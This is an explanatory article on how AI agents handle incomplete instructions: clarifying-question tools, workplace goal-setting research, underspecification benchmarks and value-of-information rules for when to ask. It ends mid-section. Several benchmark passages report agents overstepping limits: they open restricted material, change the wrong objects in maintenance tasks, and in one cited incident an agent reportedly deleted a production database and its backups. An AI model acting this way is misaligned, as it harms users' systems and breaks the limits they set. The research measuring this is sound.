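# Clarifying Questions and Collaborative Task Specification by AI Agents

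## What does it mean for an AI agent to settle a task with its user before acting?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a database connection, to carry out a task over many steps. People usually describe the task in a sentence or two and often leave something out. Some agents respond with a clarifying question, a request for information or a decision about what the task is. Others offer a choice or submit a plan before they start. The practice resembles participative goal setting at work, where the person who will do a job helps decide what the job is.

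Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for the second-quarter sales report. The company's fiscal year begins on February 1, so its second fiscal quarter runs from May to July, while the second calendar quarter runs from April to June. The request could mean either. If the company sold $2 million in each of April, May and June and $3 million in July, the calendar report comes to $6 million and the fiscal report to $7 million. Because the reports share two of their three months, a manager who expected one could easily accept the other.

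The agent might first look for the answer. Last quarter's report, if it is in the same folder, probably shows which months the company counts. If the files don't answer the question, the agent has four options.

The agent can guess without saying so, picking calendar quarters and reporting a total of $6 million. The manager doesn't have to answer any questions, and a correct guess does no harm. If the guess is wrong, the manager has to catch an error that the report doesn't flag.

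The agent can state an assumption and proceed, noting at the top of the report that it covers April to June. The manager can now spot the mistake, but only after the agent has done the work. This matters little if the report takes a few minutes to regenerate, but more if the agent has already emailed it to the board.

The agent can ask. The manager picks "fiscal" and the agent writes the $7 million report. Asking interrupts the manager and sometimes causes a long wait, since a manager who has gone to lunch comes back to a question instead of a report.

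The agent can instead propose a plan that lists the months, the ledger it will use, how it will treat returned goods and the breakdown by region, and then wait for approval. An agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed, but a plan can also expose assumptions it never recognized as doubtful, provided the manager reads closely enough to notice a detail such as "April".

Only asking and proposing a plan settle the task before the agent acts on it.

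### What a task description contains

An agent's specification is the description it works from. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for studying incomplete instructions, divides a specification into a goal, a context and a set of constraints. The goal is the intended final state, including anything the agent must deliver. The context is the inputs, the environment and any other facts the agent needs to produce the result. The constraints are rules about which actions the agent may take, what it may open and what it must leave unchanged. In the sales example, the report is the goal, the months and the ledger are context, and a rule against opening the payroll folder would be a constraint.

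A task is underspecified when its description omits something the user cares about or can be read in several ways. Huang and Li's team treat these as separate faults, missingness and ambiguity, and either can affect any of the three parts. One of their tasks is to report the exact number of lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for a suitable summary of the file. In the version with a missing goal, the user names the file but not what to deliver. In a scheduling task, the researchers remove only the rule against accessing certain material.

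That last kind of gap is hard for an agent to detect because it can finish the schedule without encountering the missing rule. Huang and colleagues still score the run against all the requirements, including those the agent never saw. This matches the position of a user who forgot to mention the rule but still cares about it, though it may seem unfair to the agent. The second quarter is a milder case because a careful reader can see that the manager's words allow two readings of the report's scope.

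How an agent handles a gap depends on both the language model and its harness, the software that assembles the model's context (all the text it works from at a given step), runs its tools and lets it communicate with the user. The same model can therefore behave differently in two products, so Huang and colleagues pair every model they test with every harness.

### How an agent asks

A language model uses a tool by writing a request in a format that the harness recognizes. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context for the model's next step. An ask-the-user tool works the same way, except that the result is the user's answer.

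One widely copied version is the AskUserQuestion tool for agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle approvals and user input*, the model writes both the questions and the possible answers. Each call can include one to four questions. Each question has a short heading, its full text, two to four options with descriptions, and a setting for whether the user may choose more than one. For the sales report, the model might write the heading "Quarter", the question "Which months should the report cover?" and the options "Fiscal (May–July)" and "Calendar (April–June)".

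The run then pauses, with no time limit, until the user answers. The developer's application displays the question in a terminal, on a web page or in a phone app. If the user may take longer than the program can reasonably stay running, the developer can have the program shut down and resume later from the saved session. Anthropic also advises developers to add an "Other" choice with a text box, because the model's options will not always include what the user wants. A manager could type "fiscal, but leave out the Dublin office", and the application would return those words as the answer.

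The application sends each question and its answer back to the model as text in its context. The model itself doesn't change, but from then on it works from a context that includes the original request, the question and the word "fiscal".

Agents request approval through the same channel as they ask clarifying questions, but for a different purpose. An agent that asks permission to delete a file has already chosen the action, whereas an agent that asks about quarters is still finding out what the user wants. Anthropic distinguishes the two, but Huang and colleagues count an explicit request for either information or permission as clarification, so their clarification rates include somewhat more than questions about what a task means.

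The harness also determines whether an agent can ask questions at all. If a developer gives a Claude agent a restricted list of tools that omits AskUserQuestion, the agent lacks this channel to the user. Subagents, which handle pieces of a main agent's work, do not have the tool either. Clarifying questions are especially common in Anthropic's plan mode, where the agent explores the existing code and asks questions before it proposes a plan.

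*Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) presents a version of the tool for Java programs that works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The agent can ask several rounds of questions before it continues. In Tzolov's demonstration, a user asks which EU country to visit next. The agent asks about interests, season and budget, learns that the user likes history and nature and will travel in the fall, and recommends Portugal, Greece and Slovenia. Tzolov says the questions removed the need for later corrections, but the demonstration includes no run without questions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

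### Assigned and participative goals at work

Psychologists studied a similar exchange between people long before language models existed. According to goal-setting theory, which Edwin Locke developed in the 1960s, people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best, as long as they are committed to the goal. Goal commitment is the determination to reach a goal, shown by refusing to lower or abandon it when the work gets hard.

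A goal is assigned if a supervisor tells a packer to fill 60 boxes an hour, and participatively set if the two discuss the job and agree on that number. A comparison of the two methods is fair only if the number is the same in both, because a discussion might produce a harder goal, and harder goals tend to raise output no matter who sets them.

Participation could help the packer in two ways. During the discussion, the packer may mention that the tape machine jams on large boxes, and the supervisor may change the order of the work. This is a cognitive benefit, because results improve through a better understanding of the task or a better plan for it. The packer may also keep up the pace through a bad week because they agreed to it, which is a motivational benefit. Both benefits could raise the number of boxes packed per hour, so that number alone can't be used to tell them apart.

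The technical report *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance*, by Latham, Steele and Saari, gives the usual argument that participation increases people's understanding of a task, their satisfaction with it and the effort they put into it. But when the researchers compared assigned goals with equally difficult goals that people had helped to set, they found no performance advantage for participation.

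Miriam Erez and her colleagues, by contrast, had found that participation raised both commitment and performance. To resolve the dispute, Erez and Gary Latham designed four experiments together, with Locke as mediator, and the three published the results in 1988 as *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*. They traced the conflict largely to how each side had assigned its goals. Latham's experimenters gave people a reason for the goal, an approach known as "tell and sell", while Erez's only told them what it was. An assigned goal that came with a reason worked about as well as one people had helped to set, so a manager could get much of the apparent benefit of participation by explaining the goal.

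*Participation in the design of performance management systems* (Kleingeld, van Tuijl and Algera, 2004) studied a new system for giving field service technicians at a Dutch photocopier supplier feedback on their results. Some technicians helped design the system, others were given a finished system and reasons to accept it ("tell and sell"), and a control group went without it. Both groups with the system improved more than the control group, and the participation group improved significantly more than the tell-and-sell group. Technicians in the participation group were also more satisfied with the program and found the feedback more useful.

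The participation here was formal and long-lasting, and it gave the technicians considerable influence, which may be why it worked better than a good explanation. The study was also a quasi-experiment, without random assignment to rule out prior differences between the groups. Technicians who help design a measurement system may get better measures as well as become more willing to act on them, so the advantage could be cognitive, motivational or both.

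### From the workplace to the agent

The workplace comparison carries over to AI agents roughly as follows.

| At work | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Manager | User |
| Worker | Agent |
| Assigned goal | A complete instruction that the user writes at the start |
| Assigned goal with a rationale | The same instruction with the user's reasons |
| Participatively set goal | A goal or plan that user and agent work out together |
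| Goal commitment | No direct counterpart; researchers can observe persistence |

The comparison is imperfect, partly because a clarifying question gives the agent very little say in the goal. When the manager answers "fiscal", the manager makes the decision and the agent learns of it. A worker who asks the boss which months to cover has not helped set the goal in the sense that Latham and Erez debated. The agent has more say when it drafts a plan that the user amends, or when it picks a task from several. Evidence about clarifying questions is therefore mainly relevant to the cognitive benefit.

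The agent may also have nothing at stake. A worker who abandons an agreed target can lose a bonus or the good opinion of colleagues, and may dislike going back on a promise. A language model probably has no counterpart to these motives. An observer can still record persistence, meaning that the agent keeps pursuing the task despite its length, obstacles or competing pressures, without claiming to know what the agent wants. Taking part in settling the task could affect persistence even without a motive. A model continues from the text in its context, so if the agent itself proposed fiscal quarters, its later steps might be more likely to keep using them. This is a conjecture that only experiments on models can test.

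The user's understanding of the task may also change in the process. The manager may not have realized that "second quarter" had two meanings. On seeing the question, the manager might remember that the board wants to compare the company with competitors that report by calendar quarter, and ask for both sets of figures. The report would then be better partly because the manager, as well as the agent, understood the task better. But the agent writes the options, and a hurried user may pick one that is only close to what they want. People who helped shape a report may also rate it more highly than they would have rated an identical report from an agent that asked nothing, which is a reason to check results against the task as well as users' opinions.

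Three runs of the sales task can separate the benefit of a better specification from the benefit of the exchange itself. In the first, the agent receives the short request and guesses. In the second, it receives the short request, asks, and learns that the manager means fiscal quarters. In the third, the manager writes "second fiscal quarter, May to July" in the original request. The first and third runs differ only in what the agent knows, so the gap between them measures the value of a better specification. The agent has the same facts in the second and third runs, so if it sticks to the fiscal months more firmly in the second, for example when the July figures are hard to extract, the exchange itself must have made the difference. Comparing the first run with the second mixes the two effects.

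This raises two questions for agents in general. The first is whether asking the user questions improves the specification enough to justify the interruption. The second is whether helping to settle the specification affects how long an agent persists at the task, compared with being given the same specification.

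## How much do incomplete instructions cost, and how much do answers recover?

To measure how much an incomplete instruction lowers an agent's success rate, researchers usually take a task with a known correct result, such as a sales report whose totals a program can check, and delete one piece of the description or make it vague. Agents then work from both the original and the altered version. The files, tools and checks stay the same, so a consistent drop in the success rate must come from the change in wording. Some studies add a third condition, in which the agent gets the altered version and can ask questions about it. A simulated user, a language model that has the original description, answers the questions.

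Suppose agents succeed on 90% of tasks with complete instructions, 40% with incomplete instructions, and 70% with incomplete instructions when they can ask questions. The incomplete instructions lower the success rate by 50 percentage points, and the answers recover 30 of them.

### What each kind of gap costs

In October 2026 Huang and colleagues reported 20,160 runs of this kind on AM-Bench. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and summarizing access logs. Each task has one complete description and six flawed ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, with five minutes per run.

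A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if the agent produced the required output and took the required steps. It is compliant if the agent broke none of the rules in the full description, even the omitted ones. The last column below is an estimate, explained later in this section.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked | Estimated success with answers |
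|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

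Every kind of gap in the instructions cut the success rate by more than half. Without a goal, agents mostly failed to finish. Part of that loss comes from the setup. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what it should produce counted as a failure. But many agents stopped without asking anything. The researchers looked closely at one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. In 112 of its 141 runs without a goal, the agent left the task unfinished and broke no rule. It had asked a question in 55 of those runs but not in the other 57.

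Agents used the most tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) when the context was ambiguous, about 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 for complete instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible data sources. The agents still succeeded in only 27.8% of those runs.

The completion check is strict about procedure, which inflates some of the losses. In one run with ambiguous constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted an access-log report that passed the content checks, but the run failed because the agent had skipped a call that lists the available tools and had opened a preview dashboard.

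Models' success rates with complete instructions did not reliably predict their success rates with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average of the five models on complete tasks, about 84%, but averaged 17% across the six kinds of gap. GLM-5.3 scored about 69% on complete tasks and 24% on incomplete ones. A buyer who relies on a benchmark that contains only well-written tasks could therefore choose the wrong model for an office where people write short requests.

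### Rules that nobody mentioned

The most worrying result is in the bottom row of the table, where agents that lacked the constraints finished slightly more often than agents with full instructions. None of their 2,880 runs succeeded, because every agent that finished had broken a rule. A user who looked only at the output would see nothing wrong. In the access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve reports, six from complete instructions and six from instructions with ambiguous constraints. All twelve were byte-for-byte identical, although the agent had opened restricted material in five of the runs.

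The wording of the damaged tasks partly guarantees the figure of zero. In the scheduling task, the version with missing constraints drops the rule against opening protected profiles, along with a warning in the profile tool's description that the agent doesn't need it. It also includes an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that follows this instruction breaks the removed rule. The result shows that an agent will use sensitive material if a request seems to invite it and nothing forbids it, but not that agents break every unstated rule they could.

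*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same danger in a less loaded way. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers software maintenance tasks such as deleting old code branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Mistakes in this work can be serious. In a 2026 incident the paper cites, an agent working on a task in a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it.

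UnderSpecBench has 69 families of tasks with 32 wordings each, for a total of 2,208 prompts. Within a family, the correct action is always the same, but the wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its object, and how far a mistake would spread. A program compares the system before and after each run, and counts the agent as overstepping if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

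Across five combinations of model and harness, agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs. The abstract reports a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but according to the body of the paper, this covers only the runs in which the agent acted. The risk to a user handing over such a request is therefore the lower range, and it rises to the higher one once the agent has decided to go ahead.

Safety fell most when the prompt left the object unclear. A run counted as safe if the agent did the right thing and nothing more. Of the runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were safe when the prompt named the exact object, but only 8.6% were when it used a phrase that fit several objects, such as "the old one". The possible harm hardly affected whether agents acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when the operation touched a contained, low-impact part of the system and in 64.0% when the same operation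 touched a shared or live part.

Agents asked more often as the object of the command became less clear, but they did not consistently ask more as the potential for harm grew. Ji and colleagues explain this by whether the agent can tell that information is missing. If five branches could be "the old one", the agent can list them and ask which the user means. A dangerous command with a clear object has no missing detail to ask about. The same explanation fits AM-Bench, where agents asked far more often when the goal was missing than when the constraints were.

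How often agents asked also varied by model and harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7%. DeepSeek V4 acted far more often than the others, so it had both the most safe successes (36.8%) and the most oversteps (46.3%) of the five model-harness combinations. A score based only on finished tasks would have counted both as successes.

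Ji and colleagues turned off all permission requests and ran the tasks in isolated containers, partly with simulated services. A product that asks for approval before each risky command would catch some of these errors, but the results still suggest that users can't count on an agent's questions to reveal which actions are forbidden. Huang and colleagues therefore advise people with little time to write down the constraints before the goal. Ji and colleagues add that the operating system should block the most destructive commands whatever the agent decides.

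### How much answers recover

Since nobody answered the agents in AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues had to estimate what answers would have been worth. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they discarded the actual result and substituted the average of three runs with the complete description, using the same task, model and harness. They left the other runs alone. In symbols, the estimated success of a run is

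(1 − C) × J + C × F,

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success of the matched runs with complete instructions.

When the instructions left out the goal, agents succeeded in about 12 of every 100 runs and asked a question in about 32. Roughly 30 of the runs with a question failed. Matched runs with complete instructions succeeded about 80% of the time, so answers would have turned around 24 of those failures into successes, raising the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the instructions left out constraints, the same calculation gives only about 3 extra successes per 100 runs. Answers would have helped there too, but agents asked a question in only 5 of those runs.

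The method probably overstates how much a question helps. It assumes that one reply restores everything the description lacked, and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start. It also ignores any rule the agent broke before asking, although in practice, if the agent has already read a confidential file, an answer can't undo that. But the estimate counts a benefit only when the agent asked. Agents asked in 37% of the failures that full information could have repaired when the goal was missing, and in 4.2% when the constraints were missing, so most of the loss remained because they didn't ask.

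How often the models asked depended heavily on the harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its damaged runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in the OpenClaw harness. Averaged over the five models, the rate was 26.6% in NullClaw and no more than 11% in any other harness.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could ask questions and get replies. The researchers built 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. A language model picked out the passages in each task description that an agent would need and could not easily guess, then deleted one or two of them. In one original task, the agent must calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then create a payroll spreadsheet. The incomplete version still names the two files and the spreadsheet's columns but omits the instruction to calculate earnings.

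Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the tasks with information deleted to see which deletions mattered. They called a deletion outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if attempts ended differently and some succeeded, and benign if the agent reliably filled in the missing information by itself. They also discarded cases where the deletion produced a different but clear task, such as "find all users between 18 and 34" becoming "find all users", because the agent would have nothing to ask about.

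In the main experiment, each agent had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. The averages across models were as follows.

| Source of the tasks | Complete | Damaged | Damaged, with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using many online tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

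On MCP-Atlas, incomplete instructions lowered scores by 52 points, and answers to clarifying questions recovered 29 of those points, a little over half. This is the cleanest comparison of the three benchmarks because each original task has exactly one incomplete version. On the other two, several incomplete versions can share an original, so the loss and recovery figures are rougher. Half of the deletions on MCP-Atlas were outcome-critical, compared with 31 of 100 on SWE-Bench Pro, which partly explains why scores fell less in code repair.

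Being able to ask a user helped mostly on tasks where the deleted information was critical to success. On the outcome-critical half of MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 14% of tasks alone and 70% when it could ask. On the benign tasks, it already passed 90% alone. GPT-5.2 passed 95% of the benign tasks alone and 85% when it could ask, but that is a difference of only two tasks out of 20.

Answers can't help an agent that doesn't ask for them. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 used the ask tool in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 11% and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never used it. Sonnet started higher than GPT-5.2, which shows that a capable agent can sometimes succeed without the missing information. Sonnet solved 45% of the code repairs that Pu and colleagues had classed as outcome-critical, so whether a deletion causes failure depends partly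 on the model.

Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions and recovered less when told that the user was busy. They ran it in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas and measured the share of each task's intermediate checks that it passed. With no remark about the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points over working alone. When the prompt described a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When the prompt said the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. Those 80 additional questions, compared with the prompt that had no remark, added only about 2 points, which would be too little to justify interrupting a user with other work to do.

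In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues either deleted details from task instructions or replaced them with vague phrases. For example, one original task asks for spreadsheet headers in a particular sky blue. The version with the color deleted says only to change the background, while the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of the tasks with deletions and 19.2% of those with vague replacements. The researchers suggest that a missing detail is easier to notice, while a vague phrase encourages a confident guess. On AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with lower success when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. This may be because their ambiguous versions often keep the right reading among several, while the vague replacements in LHAW remove it.

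The word "constraint" also has different meanings in the two studies. In AM-Bench it is usually a limit on what the agent may open or do. In LHAW it is a requirement of the result, such as a cutoff date or the number of customers to list, and leaving it out tends to make the answer visibly wrong. Agents recovered well from these gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 36.7% to 77.5% on the MCP-Atlas tasks that lacked a constraint. The poor results for missing constraints on AM-Bench therefore apply to permissions and prohibitions, not to every kind of requirement.

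Even with a user available, agents on MCP-Atlas scored 23 points lower than agents that had the complete task from the start. The simulated user had every deleted passage, so the gap must come from agents that didn't ask, asked about the wrong thing, got the answer too late, or used it badly. If the exchange itself makes an agent pursue a task more firmly, that effect was too small to make up for these failures, and LHAW doesn't measure it separately.

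### An earlier generation of coding agents

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had already used the same design on models from 2024 and 2025. They took 500 reports of real software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary without the details an agent would need. The agents worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. In the third condition, the prompt required agents to ask the user questions and allowed up to three rounds.

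All six models solved significantly more problems when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, but significantly fewer than when they had the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked 3.8 questions on average and solved 39.6% of the problems, while the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 asked 3.5 and solved 26.8%. These two reached up to 80% of their own success rates with full reports. Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its full-report rate with 2.6 questions, and DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% with 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest ratio, 89%, with 4.0 questions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many problems it solved when it could ask. One passage puts this at 41.8%, while a breakdown elsewhere implies about 62%.

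The requirement to ask was essential, because the models almost never asked otherwise. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either a full report or a summary and let them choose whether to ask questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it. When the prompt pressed Llama 3.1 to ask, it asked about more than 90% of the full reports, which needed no questions. Sonnet 4 was best at distinguishing full reports from summaries, with 89% accuracy under the strongest encouragement. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would have been recorded as not noticing that information was missing.

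These models are now well behind the leading ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. A later study of coding agents, *Ask or Assume?* (2026), describes a multi-agent system that separates looking for gaps in the instructions from writing the code. It solved 69.4% of a similar set of underspecified problems, compared with 61.2% for the setup without that separation. Its users also answered fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

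### Well-cited answers to a different question

Research reports are harder to test automatically than code repairs. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with citations. They also began with details that real users had left out of their questions. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used one such agent, DR Tulu, for two weeks. When an answer disappointed them, they revised the question until they got an answer that satisfied them.

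This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first had left out. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer (such as a comparison the researcher wanted). Some lacked more than one of these. The participants shared only conversations in which the first answer had failed, so the data don't measure how often people leave out such information in general.

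Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three research benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. Another model scored each report by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. When the researchers removed everything they could, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Removing only scope or only terminology usually lowered scores clearly, while removing only preferences lowered them less.

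One question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu's report met 83% of the criteria. When the question omitted the tonsillectomy, the report focused on patients who cough up blood from the lungs and met 42%. Less specific questions don't always lower the score, though. In another question, vaguer chemical terms led to a broader report that scored higher than the report on the original question.

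Citations were about as accurate for vague questions as for complete ones, so checking them would not show whether a report covered what the user needed. Every reference in the report on tranexamic acid could support its claim, for example, and a reader could still learn little about tonsils. Wen and colleagues measured the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them. For GPT-5.4, the share was 71% with complete questions and 69% with the vaguest ones. For DR Tulu, it was about 50% in both cases. Neither change was statistically significant. The third agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gives no explicit citations.

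The agents seldom noticed that anything was missing. The table shows what they did with the vaguest questions in one of the benchmarks, ResearchQA.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The shares differed between benchmarks. On a second one, DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated an assumption for 51% of the vaguest questions and asked about only 1%. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more points than reports whose agent hadn't noticed anything missing. Stating the assumption may not have caused the larger loss, since agents probably notice the larger gaps, which are also harder to fill correctly by guessing. The scores also don't reflect that a stated assumption gives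 the reader a chance to spot a wrong guess.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so it measures the cost of vagueness without measuring what a reply would have restored.

### Planted gaps and simulated users

Researchers remove information from complete requests because naturally vague requests rarely come with a verified complete version. For this reason, Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out vague reports written by real programmers. Without knowing what the programmer meant, they couldn't have told whether a repair improved because an answer supplied the missing information or for some other reason. When researchers remove the information themselves, they know what is missing, which makes comparisons between models or between kinds of information fairly trustworthy.

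Removing information from complete tasks is less useful for predicting losses in ordinary work, because the researchers decide how much is missing. For Ambig-SWE, the prompt told GPT-4o to write summaries too abstract for an agent to solve the problem. Real vague reports contained more error messages, code snippets and steps to reproduce the bug than these summaries did. Pu and colleagues chose how many fatal and harmless deletions to include, and a different mix would have produced a different average. The 44% success rate on damaged MCP-Atlas tasks is therefore not an estimate of how often a typical hasty request would succeed.

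Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to tell their artificial questions from human ones. It was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, barely better than guessing, so the wording is fairly natural. But the test can't show that people would leave out the same details as the artificial questions do, such as the tonsillectomy in a question about tranexamic acid.

Simulated users are also better informed than most real ones. They have the complete description in front of them, reply at once and don't lose patience. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user also knew which files had to be changed, which a person reporting a fault often doesn't know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the problems for which it obtained these locations and 37.9% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but some of the recovery probably came from answers that a real user couldn't have given.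 The simulated user in LHAW, however, answered only questions about the deleted passages and told the agent to use its own judgment on everything else, while a colleague might have volunteered something useful.

A real user may also not have the answer yet. The junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study wrote their better questions after reading a disappointing report, and some of what they added may have come from that report. If the agent had asked them about scope at the start, they might not have known what to say. A simulated user answers from a fixed description, which doesn't change in response to the work. If the sales manager ended up wanting both sets of figures, an agent that supplied both could fail a check written for only one.

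## When is a question worth its cost, and how early must it come?

Answers to clarifying questions can recover much of what a vague request loses, but each question takes some of the user's time. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have been able to weigh the two by estimating how much better the result would be, on average, if the agent knew the answer before it acted. This improvement is called the value of information, and a question is worth asking when that value outweighs the user's time.

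### What an answer is worth

Suppose the sales manager values a report on the right months at 100 and a report on the wrong months at 20, because the two periods overlap. The agent thinks the manager means fiscal quarters with probability 0.7. Asking a question interrupts the manager, which we assume subtracts 5 from the report's value.

An agent that guesses should guess fiscal. On average the manager then gets

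0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

Guessing calendar would give only 44. If the agent asks and the manager answers, the report is right whichever one the manager meant, and it is worth 100. That is 100 − 76 = 24 more than the better guess would give, so asking has a net gain of 19 after subtracting its cost of 5.

Suppose the agent finds last quarter's report, which used fiscal months, and its probability of guessing right rises to 0.95. A guess is now worth 96. The manager's answer would add only 4, less than the 5 lost by asking, so the agent should guess. Over 20 such reports, the manager would lose 80 on average from one wrong report, but 100 from answering 20 questions. With these numbers, the agent should guess whenever it is more than 93.75% sure.

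The manager may not know which months the board wants either. If there is a 50% chance that they know, asking leads to a report worth 100 half the time and leaves the agent with its guess, worth 76, the other half. The average is 88, so the value of asking falls from 24 to 12, which still exceeds the cost of 5.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule for agents based on language models. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) the worth of action a to a user who wants θ. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

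V(b) = the maximum over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a).

An answer y changes the agent's probabilities from b to b_y. The value of a question q is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent subtracts the cost of each question it could ask from that question's value, then asks the user the one with the largest positive difference. If no difference is positive, it acts without asking.

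A free answer can't make the expected result worse if the agent's probabilities are sound, because the agent could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. By the same reasoning, an answer has no value if it wouldn't change what the agent does.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. An agent that never noticed that "quarter" could mean a calendar quarter assigns fiscal quarters a probability of 1 and calculates that asking has no value. The method can help an agent decide whether to ask about a gap it has noticed, but it does little to help with unmentioned rules like those in AM-Bench.

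### Why confidence alone is a poor guide

The confidence below which an agent should ask depends on how much a mistake loses, so the simpler rule of asking below a fixed threshold, say 90%, doesn't suit every task. If the agent will email the report straight to the board, a wrong one might be worth −100 instead of 20. A mistake then loses 200 instead of 80, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 97.5% sure. If the manager only wants a rough draft, and a draft on the wrong months is worth 90, the agent shouldn't ask even if it is only 70% sure.

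Dong and colleagues tested this with a version of 20 Questions that mixed two tasks. In one, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the other, it had to pick the right diagnosis from 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 points. When each question lost the agent 0.05 points in both tasks, an agent using the value of information kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

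The researchers compared their method with rivals tuned separately for each cost, such as a fixed number of questions or a confidence threshold. Across all their tasks, the method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at a cost of 0.05, it scored 5.01 points in the mixed game, while the best rival scored 3.65. It did poorly at higher costs. When a question cost 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not have asked, so the model probably overestimated what it would learn. Its stated probabilities were also less reliable for diseases, where mistakes mattered most, than for animals.

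People seem to follow the rule roughly. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose how a bartender should respond to a customer who asks what drinks there are. Not knowing the customer's taste made them more likely to ask what the customer wanted if the menu was long, but more likely to list everything if it was short. In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask or act when told, for example, to get a pot from the cabinet. Their ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two cabinets instead of one, but no further when there were three. The ratings also rose, though by much less, when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

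### Choosing between questions

When an agent has several questions it could ask, a common method is to choose the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty the answer should remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p).

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit. The agent's 70–30 doubt about the quarter has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and a clear answer would remove all of it.

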